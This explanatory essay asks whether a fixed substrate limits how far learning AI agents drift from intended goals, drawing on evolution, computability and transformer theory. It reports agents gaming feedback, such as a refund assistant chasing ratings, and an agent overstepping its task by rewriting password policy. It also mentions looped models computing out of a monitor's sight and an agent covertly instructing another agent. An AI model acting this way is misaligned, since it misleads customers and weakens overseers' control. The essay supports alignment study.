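# Does a fixed substrate limit how far a learning AI can drift from its intended goals?

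## What is held fixed, what can change, and what counts as drift

A learning AI system is a program whose behaviour changes with experience. Some part of it usually stays the same, such as the chips it runs on, the design of its neural network, or the procedure by which it learns. That unchanged part is the system's substrate. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a fixed substrate limits how far such a system can move away from the goals its makers intended. Biologists have argued over a related question for much longer, because living things share much of their chemistry and have still produced very varied forms.

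A company might run a customer-service assistant on a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to produce text, and never retrain the model. After each job, the assistant writes a short note on what it did and how the customer rated it. Before each new job, it reads the notes that look relevant. Customers who get refunds leave good ratings. After some months, a great many notes record refunds and good ratings, and the assistant starts offering refunds to people who only wanted to know where their parcel was. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) opens with an agent much like this one and reports similar shortcuts in experiments with leading models.

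### The layers of a learning system

The assistant's conduct changed even though nobody changed its model, because the model is only one layer of the system. The hardware is the bottom layer. It carries out the arithmetic and will run any program that fits on it. The architecture is the layout of the neural network and the operations it performs. Even when the architecture is fixed, training can change the weights, which are the numbers in the network (often billions of them). The learning rule is the procedure that adjusts the weights. For most neural networks it is gradient descent, which calculates the direction to move each weight to reduce the error on the training examples, moves them all slightly, and repeats. An engineer can keep the same rule and get very different weights by changing the examples.

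A frozen-weight agent is an AI agent (a system that takes actions, usually by calling other programs) whose weights no longer change because training has stopped. Its memory, instructions, tools and surroundings can still change. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) counts new users, new incentives and changes to the model itself among the causes of drift in agents.

Shao and colleagues write the changeable parts of an agent as θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow), where the workflow is the order in which the agent does things. After each task, an update rule f produces the next version, θ<sub>i+1</sub> = f(θ<sub>i</sub>, τ<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>), where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it got. In the refund case, the model stays the same in every version and f only adds notes to the memory. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, divide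 agents in much the same way but call the workflow "architecture". They also require that a change persist and alter how the agent acts later, so an assistant that follows an unusual instruction once has not evolved.

The layers differ in how easily people can inspect and undo them. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, notes that a reviewer can read an agent's written self-description, compare it with last week's and restore the old one. Memory is harder to inspect because the reviewer can read the notes without knowing how strongly they will influence the next decision. Weights are harder still to read, and retraining differs in kind from giving a new instruction because, as Tallam puts it, a change to weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction".

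The refund assistant's weights are fixed but its memory is not, so it is a mistake to infer from the fixed weights that the whole substrate is fixed. If F is the frozen network, x is a customer's message and m is the notes, the assistant's reply depends on F(x, m). The reply to the same x can therefore change as m grows, even though F never changes. The system's reachable set is all the behaviours it could come to show through the kinds of change open to it. For this assistant, that means every way of answering customers that some obtainable set of notes would produce. If the company also allowed retraining, F could change too, and the reachable set would include the behaviours of whatever other networks the learning rule could find within the same architecture.

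### What counts as goal drift

Goal drift is a lasting change in what a system pursues, away from what its makers intended. Finding a new way to pursue the same goal is not drift. For example, if a courier firm collapses and the assistant starts refunding lost parcels because it can no longer trace them, it is still helping customers as the company wanted.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. A support agent is asked to find out why one user cannot log in. Looking up flags on that user's account widens the search but still serves the task. If the agent then decides that the organisation's password policy is to blame and starts rewriting the rules for everyone else, it has taken up a different objective without approval from anyone with the authority to give it. That approval is a large part of the test Siu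 and colleagues propose. A single overreach of this sort is a security failure, and it becomes drift if the agent goes on treating password policy as part of its job.

An agent can also come to treat a means as an end. The refund assistant first used good ratings as a sign that it had helped someone, but it came to act as though the ratings were its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, use "intrinsification" to mean adopting an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent one. Other changes in memory are milder. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes goal drift from semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts a stored fact, and from procedural drift, in which an agent settles into a clumsy way of doing something. Either could lead to goal drift, but an agent with a garbled fact in its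 notes may still be trying to do its job.

Some systems have the wrong goal from the start. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained by reward on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. It had learned to move right, which in training had earned the same reward as going for the coin. The agent's goal was the same in training and testing, and only the coin's position had changed. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

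One way to tell such a fault from drift is to put an early copy of the system in the situation where the later one misbehaves. If the early copy misbehaves too, the fault was there all along. With frozen weights, the result depends on whether the later assistant's notes are copied too. A fresh assistant with no notes answers the parcel question properly, so the assistant as a whole has drifted. If it is given the notes, it will start offering refunds at once, because the weights are the same and the network was susceptible from the first day. It seems sensible to call this drift, because customers deal with the whole assistant, including its notes, but the choice is partly a matter of words, and one could also call the susceptibility a hidden fault.

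All this assumes that an observer can tell what a system is pursuing from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the observer must also assume something about how well the agent plans. Let π be a policy, the full account of what an agent does in each situation. Let R be a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and let p be a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Then for any π and any R there is some p with p(R) = π, because one can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. More troublingly, an agent that wants the opposite of R and always chooses what it wants least behaves exactly like a competent agent that wants R. Preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the problem, because these perverse explanations are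 about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but the theorem covers any policy.

Arike and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by giving the agent a written goal. The agent manages a simulated investment fund and is told, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Some stocks serve that goal and others serve a rival goal, profit, so money spent on one group cannot go to the other. A baseline run shows how the agent invests without added pressure. The researchers then add pressure, such as emails from unhappy investors, and measure how far the share of the budget spent on stocks that serve the assigned goal falls below the baseline. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift score of 0.2. The baseline serves as the assumption about planning because it includes the agent's ordinary mistakes, so only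 deviations beyond them count as drift. Arike and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the model.

Their score adds up investments over the whole run, so an early lapse still counts at the end. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instead scored the portfolio at each step, so the score can return to zero if an agent strays and comes back. This better fits the idea of drift as a lasting change. Neither score can distinguish a changed goal from a misread instruction. In one test by Menon and colleagues, GPT-5-mini kept to its goal imperfectly until the instruction explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

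A clean baseline is hard to get outside a simulation. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with memory changes from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change. They include goal-drift detection among the checks that must continue after an agent enters service.

### Terms from the study of evolution

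Much of the evidence on fixed substrates comes from biology and from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. A genotype is an inherited description, and a phenotype is the form and behaviour it produces. In RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, the genotype is the sequence of units along the chain, and the phenotype is the shape the chain folds into. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that determines which phenotype each genotype produces, and for RNA this rule comes from the physics of folding. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* reports that the roughly 17 million possible sequences of 12 units fold into only 57 shapes. Mutations that keep the chain at 12 units can never produce another shape. Chains of 20 units fold into 11,218 shapes, so the number of reachable shapes depends heavily on whether the chain can grow.

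Evolvability is the capacity of a system to produce heritable variation that can be useful. Biologists disagree on the definition, and *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* sets out several, including the variation a population already contains and the useful variation it could still produce. In the interview *Beyond Darwin*, the biologist Marc Kirschner compares organisms with mechanical devices. A random change to a device either does nothing or breaks it, while an organism often survives the change and keeps working. Changes can then accumulate without visible effect. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which bacteria accumulated mutations in the gene for a glowing protein without any effect on how the protein worked. When the researchers then selected for a shift from yellow to green light, these mutations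 helped the bacteria evolve the new colour.

Open-endedness is the continued production of novelty without a plateau. The standard example is life on Earth, which may include a trillion species of microbe alone, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019). The paper also discusses a very simple program that keeps generating new entities, but they are statistically much alike, and few people would call that inventive. There is still no agreed way to say which novelty is interesting. The paper relays another view, which matters for AI, that machine learning searches a space of fixed size while evolution enlarges its space as it goes. It is not obvious which description fits an agent that writes its own notes and adds its own tools.

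The table compares four kinds of system. A digital organism is a small program that copies itself, with errors, inside a simulated world.

| System | What stays fixed | What varies | Where the variation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Genetic code, basic cell chemistry | DNA sequence | Copying errors, DNA from other cells |
| Digital organism | Instruction set, rules of the simulated world | The program's own instructions | Random copying errors |
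| Human being, over one life | Genome (very nearly), overall plan of the brain | Connections in the brain, habits, tools, institutions | Learning, teaching, invention |
| Frozen-weight AI agent | Architecture, weights | Notes, instructions, tools, surroundings | The agent's own writing, feedback, changes by users |

The entries in the first column are fixed only to a degree. Ordinary *E. coli* bacteria make about 2.2 to 2.6 copying errors per ten billion DNA bases per generation, according to figures in *Genomic signatures highlight stress-response evasion and translational tuning as key drivers*. Their genome has some 4.6 million bases, so this is roughly one mutation in every thousand cell divisions. But the rate rose in two of the study's lineages, which suddenly picked up 175 and 280 mutations, most plausibly because their DNA-repair machinery had failed.

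The comparison between evolution and AI is loose, partly because mutations happen whether or not they help and selection sorts the results afterwards, whereas gradient descent calculates a helpful direction before it changes anything. *How evolution learns to generalise* narrows this gap somewhat by arguing that past selection can shape how organisms develop, so that later mutations more often produce something useful. It likens this capacity, called evolvability, to generalisation, which is a learning system's ability to handle cases it has not met.

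Selection also needs variants that persist or multiply at different rates. A thousand assistants would be a population of such variants if the company copied the best-rated ones, but one assistant with one notebook is not. Some writers hold that selection would act on hardware and code together once machines built their own replacements.

### Impossible, improbable or slow

A fixed substrate can limit a system by making an outcome impossible, improbable, or slow to arrive. People often argue for one of these limits and then conclude that a different one holds.

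An outcome is impossible if it lies outside the reachable set. For example, a 12-unit RNA chain can fold into only 57 shapes, so a fifty-eighth is impossible. Showing that an outcome is impossible takes a proof or a complete count of what is reachable, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. Not observing an outcome for a long time is much weaker evidence.

An improbable outcome is reachable, but only by a few routes. *The Arrival of the Frequent* examines a large group of RNA sequences that all fold into the same shape and calculates which new shapes single mutations produce. Some appear many orders of magnitude more often than others. Other shapes never appear, including some that a great many sequences outside the group fold into. A single mutation can't produce those shapes from that group, though a series of mutations may.

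An outcome can be slow but certain, as when it takes a thousand small steps and each is sure to follow the last. An outcome that is improbable on any one try can also become likely over time. If it has the same chance p at every try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it within n tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p at one in a million, a million tries give about a 63% chance and five million give more than 99%. But if the chance keeps shrinking, the outcome may never become likely. Chances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1/2, so the chance of ever seeing the outcome is at most 1/2, even with infinitely many tries. The chance that a system eventually drifts therefore depends on whether its odds of drifting hold steady as it learns.

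The company with the refund assistant needs an impossibility result to promise that no set of notes could ever lead the assistant to forge a receipt. If forgery is merely improbable, the number of jobs matters. At odds of one in a million per job, a firm that handles ten million jobs a day would see about ten forgeries a day. If bad habits take months to build up, wiping the notes every week may be enough to prevent them.

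## What finite memory and fixed rules exclude in theory

A computer with n bits of memory has 2<sup>n</sup> possible states, because each bit is either 0 or 1. Suppose the computer is closed, so that nothing enters from outside, and deterministic, so that each state leads to exactly one next state. After 2<sup>n</sup> steps it has gone through a sequence of 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state must have occurred twice. The same states follow it each time, so the computer repeats the same loop from then on, whatever program it runs.

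The bound is only useful for very small memories. At a billion steps a second, a machine with 40 bits of memory must repeat a state within about 18 minutes. With 89 bits the limit is about 20 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. With 300 bits, enough to store 37 letters of plain text, it is about 6 × 10<sup>73</sup> years, and an ordinary phone has billions of bits. Many machines loop much sooner than the bound requires. If each state's successor were chosen at random, a machine with n bits would typically repeat a state after roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, but for 300 bits that is still more than 10<sup>28</sup> years.

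The bound also limits only how long a machine can keep reaching new states. The machine may pass through every state it has, including all the ones its makers would hate, before it repeats any of them. The refund assistant is not closed, because customers keep writing to it, so it can return to an earlier state and then do something different. Its number of states is still finite, but it may never settle into a loop.

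### Automata whose rules change

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, used the recurrence bound to define open-endedness for finite systems. They worked with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. The ends of the row join to make a ring. At every step, a table determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, so the table has eight entries, and there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible tables, known as rules. The entries of rule 30, for example, are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

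An isolated ring of w cells with a fixed rule must repeat within 2<sup>w</sup> steps. Adams and colleagues study a ring, the "organism", that is acted on by an outside "environment". The organism shows unbounded evolution if its sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, runs for more than 2<sup>w</sup> steps without repeating. It shows innovation if no fixed rule, from any starting state, would take an isolated ring of the same width through the same sequence of states. A system must show both to count as open-ended.

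They tried three ways of changing the organism's rule at each step. In the self-referring version, the next rule depends on the organism's state, its current rule and the state of the environment. The environment is a second ring with its own fixed rule. In the externally driven version, the next rule depends only on the environment, which is eight cells wide so that its eight bits can serve as the organism's new table. The random version has no environment, and in the main runs each entry in the organism's table flips with probability one half at every step.

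The self-referring version changes its rule by counting patterns. In the paper's example, an organism of four cells runs rule 30 beside an environment of six cells. The procedure checks each three-cell pattern that occurs in the organism and flips its entry in the rule table if the pattern is at least as common there as in the environment. Only 101 qualifies. Its entry is the third digit of rule 30's table, 00011110, so the table becomes 00111110, which is rule 62. The organism then updates its cells by rule 62, and the counting starts again.

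The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended. The last four columns are for the self-referring version, with environments of different widths relative to the organism.

| Organism width (cells) | Random | Externally driven | Self-referring, environment 1× | 1.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.42 | 42.47 | 0.02 | 6.52 | 10.81 | 28.14 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 11.54 | 0.38 | 2.28 | 2.94 | 9.65 |
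| 5 | 2.76 | 10.43 | 3.41 | 7.04 | 7.5 | 8.64 |
| 6 | 0.0052 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 5.82 |
| 7 | 0.00047 | 0.7 | 1.06 | 2.95 | 4.39 | 5.34 |

Rings with a fixed rule produced no open-ended runs at any width, and neither did self-referring organisms with an environment half as wide as themselves. Adams and colleagues favour the self-referring version because its rate of open-ended runs declines less as the organism grows, and because a larger environment raises that rate without changing the mechanism. The random and externally driven versions produced no open-ended runs at a width of eight.

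The case for self-reference is weaker than it looks. The rate still falls from 28% to 5% in the column with the largest environment. Part of the decline in the externally driven organisms is probably because their environment stayed at eight cells, so it shrank relative to them as they grew. Widths of three to seven are also a narrow range for projecting a trend.

The zeros for fixed rules are even less informative, because they follow from the definitions. An isolated ring with a fixed rule fails the first test by the recurrence argument. A stretch of cells inside a larger ring can pass, since its neighbours keep disturbing it, but Adams and colleagues consider this trivial because one fixed rule still governs the whole ring. They say they built the definitions to exclude it. They also suggest that a better test of innovation might compare the organism with systems under any fixed rule,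 not only the 256 elementary ones, and they expect fewer runs to pass that test.

The four-cell organism, its eight-entry table and its six-cell environment together take up 4 + 8 + 6 = 18 bits, and the rule that updates them never changes. The whole system is closed and deterministic, so it must repeat within 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 steps, compared with 16 for the organism alone. The experiment therefore shows that part of a system can go longer without repeating than its own memory would allow, by using memory elsewhere in the system, but it does not show that unchanging laws prevent novelty.

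The organism doesn't gain any new states either. A three-cell ring has eight states under any rule, and only the order in which it visits them is new. Order can matter a great deal, since paying a claim before checking it is different from checking it first. The refund assistant's notes play much the same part as the organism's stored table.

### One machine, any program

A Turing machine is an idealised computer in which a fixed set of rules controls a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal. In a simplified form of the standard definition, which Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) give in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, U is universal if every Turing machine T has a description ⟨T⟩ such that U(⟨T⟩x) = T(x) for every input x. U can therefore do the work of any other Turing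 machine once it has that machine's description on its tape, without any change to its own rules.

Fixed rules therefore need not exclude any behaviour that a computer could produce. A real computer has finite memory, so it can run only programs that fit in that memory along with their intermediate results. This limit rarely matters for goal drift, because bad behaviour is often simpler than good behaviour. For example, a program that grants every refund claim is shorter than one that judges each claim on its merits.

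But a universal machine may never run a given program. A laptop could run a virus, but if a chess program is all anyone can load onto it, it will only play chess. The hardware doesn't impose that restriction. Anyone who wants to limit a learning system therefore has to look at which layers can change and what may change them.

Inspecting programs before they run is an obvious safeguard, but Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, limits it. The theorem states that if a property concerns what a program computes rather than how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no checking program can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

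The proof rests on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write another that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. Now suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever forge a receipt. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then forges a receipt if P stops. The new program forges a receipt exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

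The theorem rules out a single method of verification that works for all programs, but people do prove things about particular programs. A checker may also answer "don't know", and a cautious company could refuse to run any program that gets that answer. The theorem doesn't apply to a closed machine with n bits, because an inspector could run it until it repeats and see everything it does. That might take 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so the inspector would still need a better method for a large machine. The theorem limits what an inspector can find out, but it doesn't make drift more likely, and a program that nobody can verify may behave perfectly well for ever.

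### Open-ended growth and prediction

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues ask whether a system that evolves without end must also be unpredictable. Each system they study follows one fixed, computable rule but has infinitely many possible states. A state counts as adapted to an environment if a short enough program can compute the environment from that state. In one of their examples, an organism searching for food on a grid is adapted if a short set of rules, applied to its DNA, gives the food's coordinates.

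Hernández-Orozco and colleagues take open-endedness to mean growing complexity. The usual measure of a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By that measure, random strings score very highly, and even a program that just counts 1, 2, 3 and so on produces ever more complex states. The researchers therefore use measures that give random strings low scores. One is sophistication, roughly the length of the part of a description that captures structure rather than noise. For strong open-endedness, they also require that complexity never drop by much as it grows overall.

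Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that if a system shows strong open-endedness and repeatedly adapts to its environment, no algorithm can compute the times at which it is adapted. If an algorithm could, the algorithm and the number i would together describe the i-th of those times. The algorithm has a fixed length, and for infinitely many values of i the number has no pattern, so almost all the structure in the description is in the algorithm and hardly grows. A state of the system is about as complex as the time at which it occurs, so the states would hardly grow in structure either, contradicting strong open-endedness.

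In this framework, a fixed rule does not prevent endless growth, but that growth cannot be forecast in general. The result does not carry over directly to real AI systems. It requires infinitely many states, whereas on a finite closed machine every adaptation time could in principle be found by running the machine until it looped. The paper's own example of strong open-endedness, based on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's model of evolving programs, follows a rule that no computer could carry out. The theorem is also about adaptation rather than goals, so an unpredictable system might keep finding surprising ways to do exactly what its makers wanted.

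### What a frozen transformer can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and their limits are more specific. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the network does a small calculation at every position using information from other positions, and it can do all of these calculations at once. One pass produces one new token. A longer text requires more calculations in each layer, but the number of sequential steps in a pass stays the same.

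This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and gives the model the list of shuffles. The obvious way to find where each cup ends up is to follow the shuffles in order, but a long list has more shuffles than the network has layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with simple logic and majority votes, while growing no faster than some power of the input's length. Most theorists believe the cup problem lies outside this class, though nobody has proved it.

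A transformer can get round the limit by writing down intermediate steps, or a chain of thought. It could write the order of the cups after each shuffle and read it back before the next. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. The left half means that t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. The right half means that an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer with memory roughly proportional to the number of tokens written.

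To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that uses its own text as the tape. Each token records one step of the Turing machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and which way the head moved. The network computes the head's current position by adding up all the recorded moves. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place and reads the symbol written there.

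A transformer that generates a number of tokens proportional to the input's length can solve the cup problem and any other problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the length. But a number of tokens that grows only with the logarithm of the length adds very little. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that a model generating so few tokens stays within TC<sup>0</sup>, a tighter limit than Merrill and Sabharwal had given.

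These constructions depend on idealised networks. In many of them, each position attends only to the best-matching earlier positions, while real models use softmax, a softer weighting that gives every position some influence. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can also compute anything a Turing machine can. Their construction is extremely slow because the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of steps it imitates.

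Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid the slowdown by letting the network grow slightly, with the logarithm of the longest computation it must handle. Their networks use the coarse 16-bit numbers that real models use. They also study a model that from time to time writes a summary and continues from the summary alone. The amount of text it must hold at once depends on how much memory the task needs, not on how long the task takes. An agent that keeps notes between jobs works similarly.

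A transformer can also get more steps without writing text, by running its internal results through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses these looped transformers, which can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. This matters for oversight because a looped model may do a long calculation without writing out steps that a monitor could read.

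Real models also have a limit on how much text they can take in at once, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>1,280,000</sup> ways to fill that window. A closed, deterministic model that could see only its latest 256,000 tokens would eventually have to repeat itself, but this recurrence bound, like the earlier one, is too large to matter in practice.

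None of these limits rules out much goal drift. They apply to problems that need more sequential steps as inputs grow longer, and most undesirable goals don't require solving such problems. For example, a model that has drifted toward approving every refund can do so in a single pass.

### What a prompt can draw out of frozen weights

In all these results, a different task may require different weights. When the model is frozen, only the prompt (the text given to the model, including any notes) can change. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single finite transformer Γ can compute every computable function φ, given a suitable prompt π<sub>φ</sub> for each. Each prompt works for inputs x of any length.

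The prompt is a program in a very small language. Its instructions move one of two heads left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the symbol under a head, or halt. Qiu and colleagues set the weights of Γ so that it carries out these instructions one at a time and records its progress in a chain of thought, which makes Γ a universal machine in the form of a transformer. A computation that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine needs at most about t log t tokens. Γ cannot have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many and it has a finite number of weights.

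Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee a limited reachable set. However, Qiu and colleagues built their network by hand and proved only that such a network exists. A network whose weights are all zero is at the other extreme, giving the same reply to every prompt. The behavior that notes can elicit from a particular trained model depends on where the model lies between these extremes, which the theorem doesn't establish.

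Counting gives one limit that holds for any weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> prompts of 1,000 tokens. Suppose a deterministic model must answer yes or no to each of 17,000 customers. There are 2<sup>17,000</sup> possible patterns of answers, which is more than 10<sup>5,000</sup>, so no prompt of that length can produce some of them. This is a true impossibility result, but it offers little comfort because it guarantees only that some patterns are missing. In a network like Γ, these would be patterns with no short description, so the limit would not exclude a simple pattern such as answering yes to every customer.

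### From what is possible to what training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training can't solve a problem if no setting of the weights can solve it, and that training may never find a working setting even if one exists. The same holds for goals. A proof that some weights, or some notes, would turn the refund assistant into a forger doesn't show how likely the assistant is to arrive at them.

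Brösamle and Eckstein tested how well the theory predicts what small transformers learn. They trained networks to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a standard search, in which the solver tries a digit and backtracks when it fails. A six-layer network learned this well when it could write summaries. Without summaries, a network of the same size trained on searches of up to 16,384 tokens performed poorly long before it reached that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, as their theory suggested, while higher numerical precision, the remedy earlier theory had suggested, made almost no difference.

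A larger network with summaries, trained only on searches of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. So a network can apply a learned procedure to searches far longer than those it trained on. But Brösamle and Eckstein warn that even their more realistic theory overestimates what networks learn. For example, transformers are hard to train on cup-shuffling tasks, even though weights that solve them exist.

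Jiang and colleagues prove that, for the problems their construction covers, a learner that has seen all inputs up to some sufficient length will find a network that is right at every length. The proof assumes an idealised learner that chooses among all the networks that fit the examples and favours small, simple ones. Gradient descent does not compare all these networks, and it may settle on one that fits the examples but fails on anything longer.

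## How new kinds of behaviour arise in a fixed space of designs

Counting a system's states doesn't distinguish new kinds of behaviour from variations on old ones. A ring of cells reaching its hundredth pattern is doing the same kind of thing as when it reached its tenth, whereas the first animals to fly were doing something no animal had done before. A refund assistant isn't a concern if it only words its apologies in a hundred ways, but it might be if it starts doing a new kind of thing.

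### Three kinds of novelty

*Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) sorts novelties into three classes by how much an observer must change their description of a system to account for them. The observer has a model of the system's parts and how they can vary, and a meta-model, which contains the general concepts used to build the model. For example, someone watching simulated creatures might have a model that covers the number and length of their limbs, and a meta-model with concepts such as "limb" and "moving along the ground". *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) keeps this scheme but renames the classes.

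| Kind of novelty | What the observer must change | Example in biology | Example among simulated creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nothing, because the model already covers it | A new species with a different number of vertebrae | A limb of a new length |
| Expansive | The model, but not the concepts behind it | A chemical that no earlier metabolic reaction used | Walking on legs, where creatures had only slithered |
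| Transformational | The concepts | Winged flight, sight | Flight, where creatures had only moved along the ground |

Taylor calls these "potential" examples because how each one is classed depends on the observer's model. An observer whose original model already included flying would class flight as exploratory. Banzhaf and colleagues compare each novelty with the observer's current model, so only the first change of a given kind counts as transformational. Taylor compares each novelty with the observer's original model, because later changes of the same kind also open up new possibilities.

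A system is open-ended in one of these senses if it keeps producing useful novelties of that kind. Banzhaf and colleagues don't count exploratory novelty as open-endedness, but Taylor does, because a finite space can be too large to exhaust. For example, proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 standard types, so a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences. If evolution had tested 10<sup>27</sup> of these every second since the universe began, it would have tried fewer than one in 10<sup>85</sup>. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical open-endedness, in which novelty never stops, from effective open-endedness, in which a system produces enough novelty for any practical purpose. For a closed finite machine, the recurrence bound rules out only the theoretical kind.

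### Why the building blocks matter

Taylor's main claim is that ordinary Darwinian evolution explores a given space of behaviours, while new kinds of behaviour depend on what organisms consist of and on the laws of their surroundings. He begins by writing the development of an organism as

p = M<sub>L</sub>(g, c<sub>a</sub>, c<sub>b</sub>)

where g is the genotype, p is the phenotype and M is the map between them. The local conditions are c<sub>a</sub> for non-living things and c<sub>b</sub> for other organisms, and L stands for the fixed laws of the world. Another function determines how long p lives and how often it reproduces, and another makes the altered copies.

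Suppose all three functions stay the same and the organisms don't affect one another. The population improves until no available mutation helps, then stops. It might start improving again if the organisms evolve better ways to mutate, or ways of developing that make more mutations useful, but it will still stop once it reaches the highest score possible in its world. To keep improving, the organisms need conditions that keep changing, such as prey that get faster as their predators do, or a landscape that the organisms themselves keep altering.

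Taylor works through thirteen such routes and finds that all of them keep a population moving within its existing space of phenotypes. For example, limbs can keep changing length forever without a new ability such as flight appearing. This conclusion partly reflects how he set up the problem, since his formulas take the space of phenotypes as given and could hardly describe its growth. But it explains why adding more competition or more sophisticated mutation to a simulation may produce only more variations within the same space.

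New kinds of behaviour can arise through parts that have properties in several domains, which Taylor calls "transdomain bridges". Taylor imagines a wound spring that turns a cogwheel, which turns another cogwheel. If someone adds a cam that pushes a rod against a metal sheet once per turn, the device, which had previously produced only movement, also makes a regular sound, because metal makes a noise when something strikes it. If such devices could reproduce, selection could now act on the sound. Biologists call this exaptation, where a structure that selection favoured for one property turns out to be useful for another.

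The other way is through combination. Arranging instructions into a program can produce a function that none of the instructions has, whereas joining batteries end to end only produces more of the voltage each one already supplied. Similarly, rhodopsin, the protein that lets eyes detect light, uses the same amino acids as proteins that have nothing to do with light. Combining batteries can still make something new possible, because a higher voltage may set off a reaction that a lower one could not. Taylor borrows a similar example from Richard Dawkins, in which the first animal with a segmented body may have been unremarkable, but its descendants used their segments to move in new ways.

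Neither route needs a longer genome or a new genetic alphabet. A mutation that swaps one amino acid for another moves the organism to a different point in the same genetic space. Whether the resulting protein responds to light depends on chemistry, which is part of M<sub>L</sub>, not on the size of that space. A fixed genetic space can therefore contain transformational novelties. A longer genome makes more genetic variants possible, but this only helps if the extra genes can specify new traits.

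Taylor then asks where the additional possibilities come from, and answers that for living things the "extra space was always there" in the laws of physics and chemistry. A molecule of rhodopsin would have responded to light even if no organism had ever made one. The observer's model expands to include something it had been missing, while the reachable set stays the same size.

A system in impoverished surroundings will therefore stop producing new kinds of behaviour sooner. Taylor notes that most simulated evolution uses very impoverished worlds, and that the most impressive transformational novelties in artificial systems have come from physical devices, including an evolved circuit that worked as a radio. He suggests that the internet could give programs richer surroundings, for example by letting trading agents find new sources of data for themselves.

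Suppose the refund assistant can write in a box for delivery instructions in the shop's database, and a second AI agent in the warehouse reads that box. Anything the assistant writes there can act as an instruction to the other agent, although the designers think of the box as storage. The assistant could discover this by chance, with no change to its weights, and the designers would have to add "sending orders to the warehouse" to their model of what it does. They would probably not have tested for this behaviour, though it might not be goal drift, since the assistant could be using the box to get a lost parcel to its owner.

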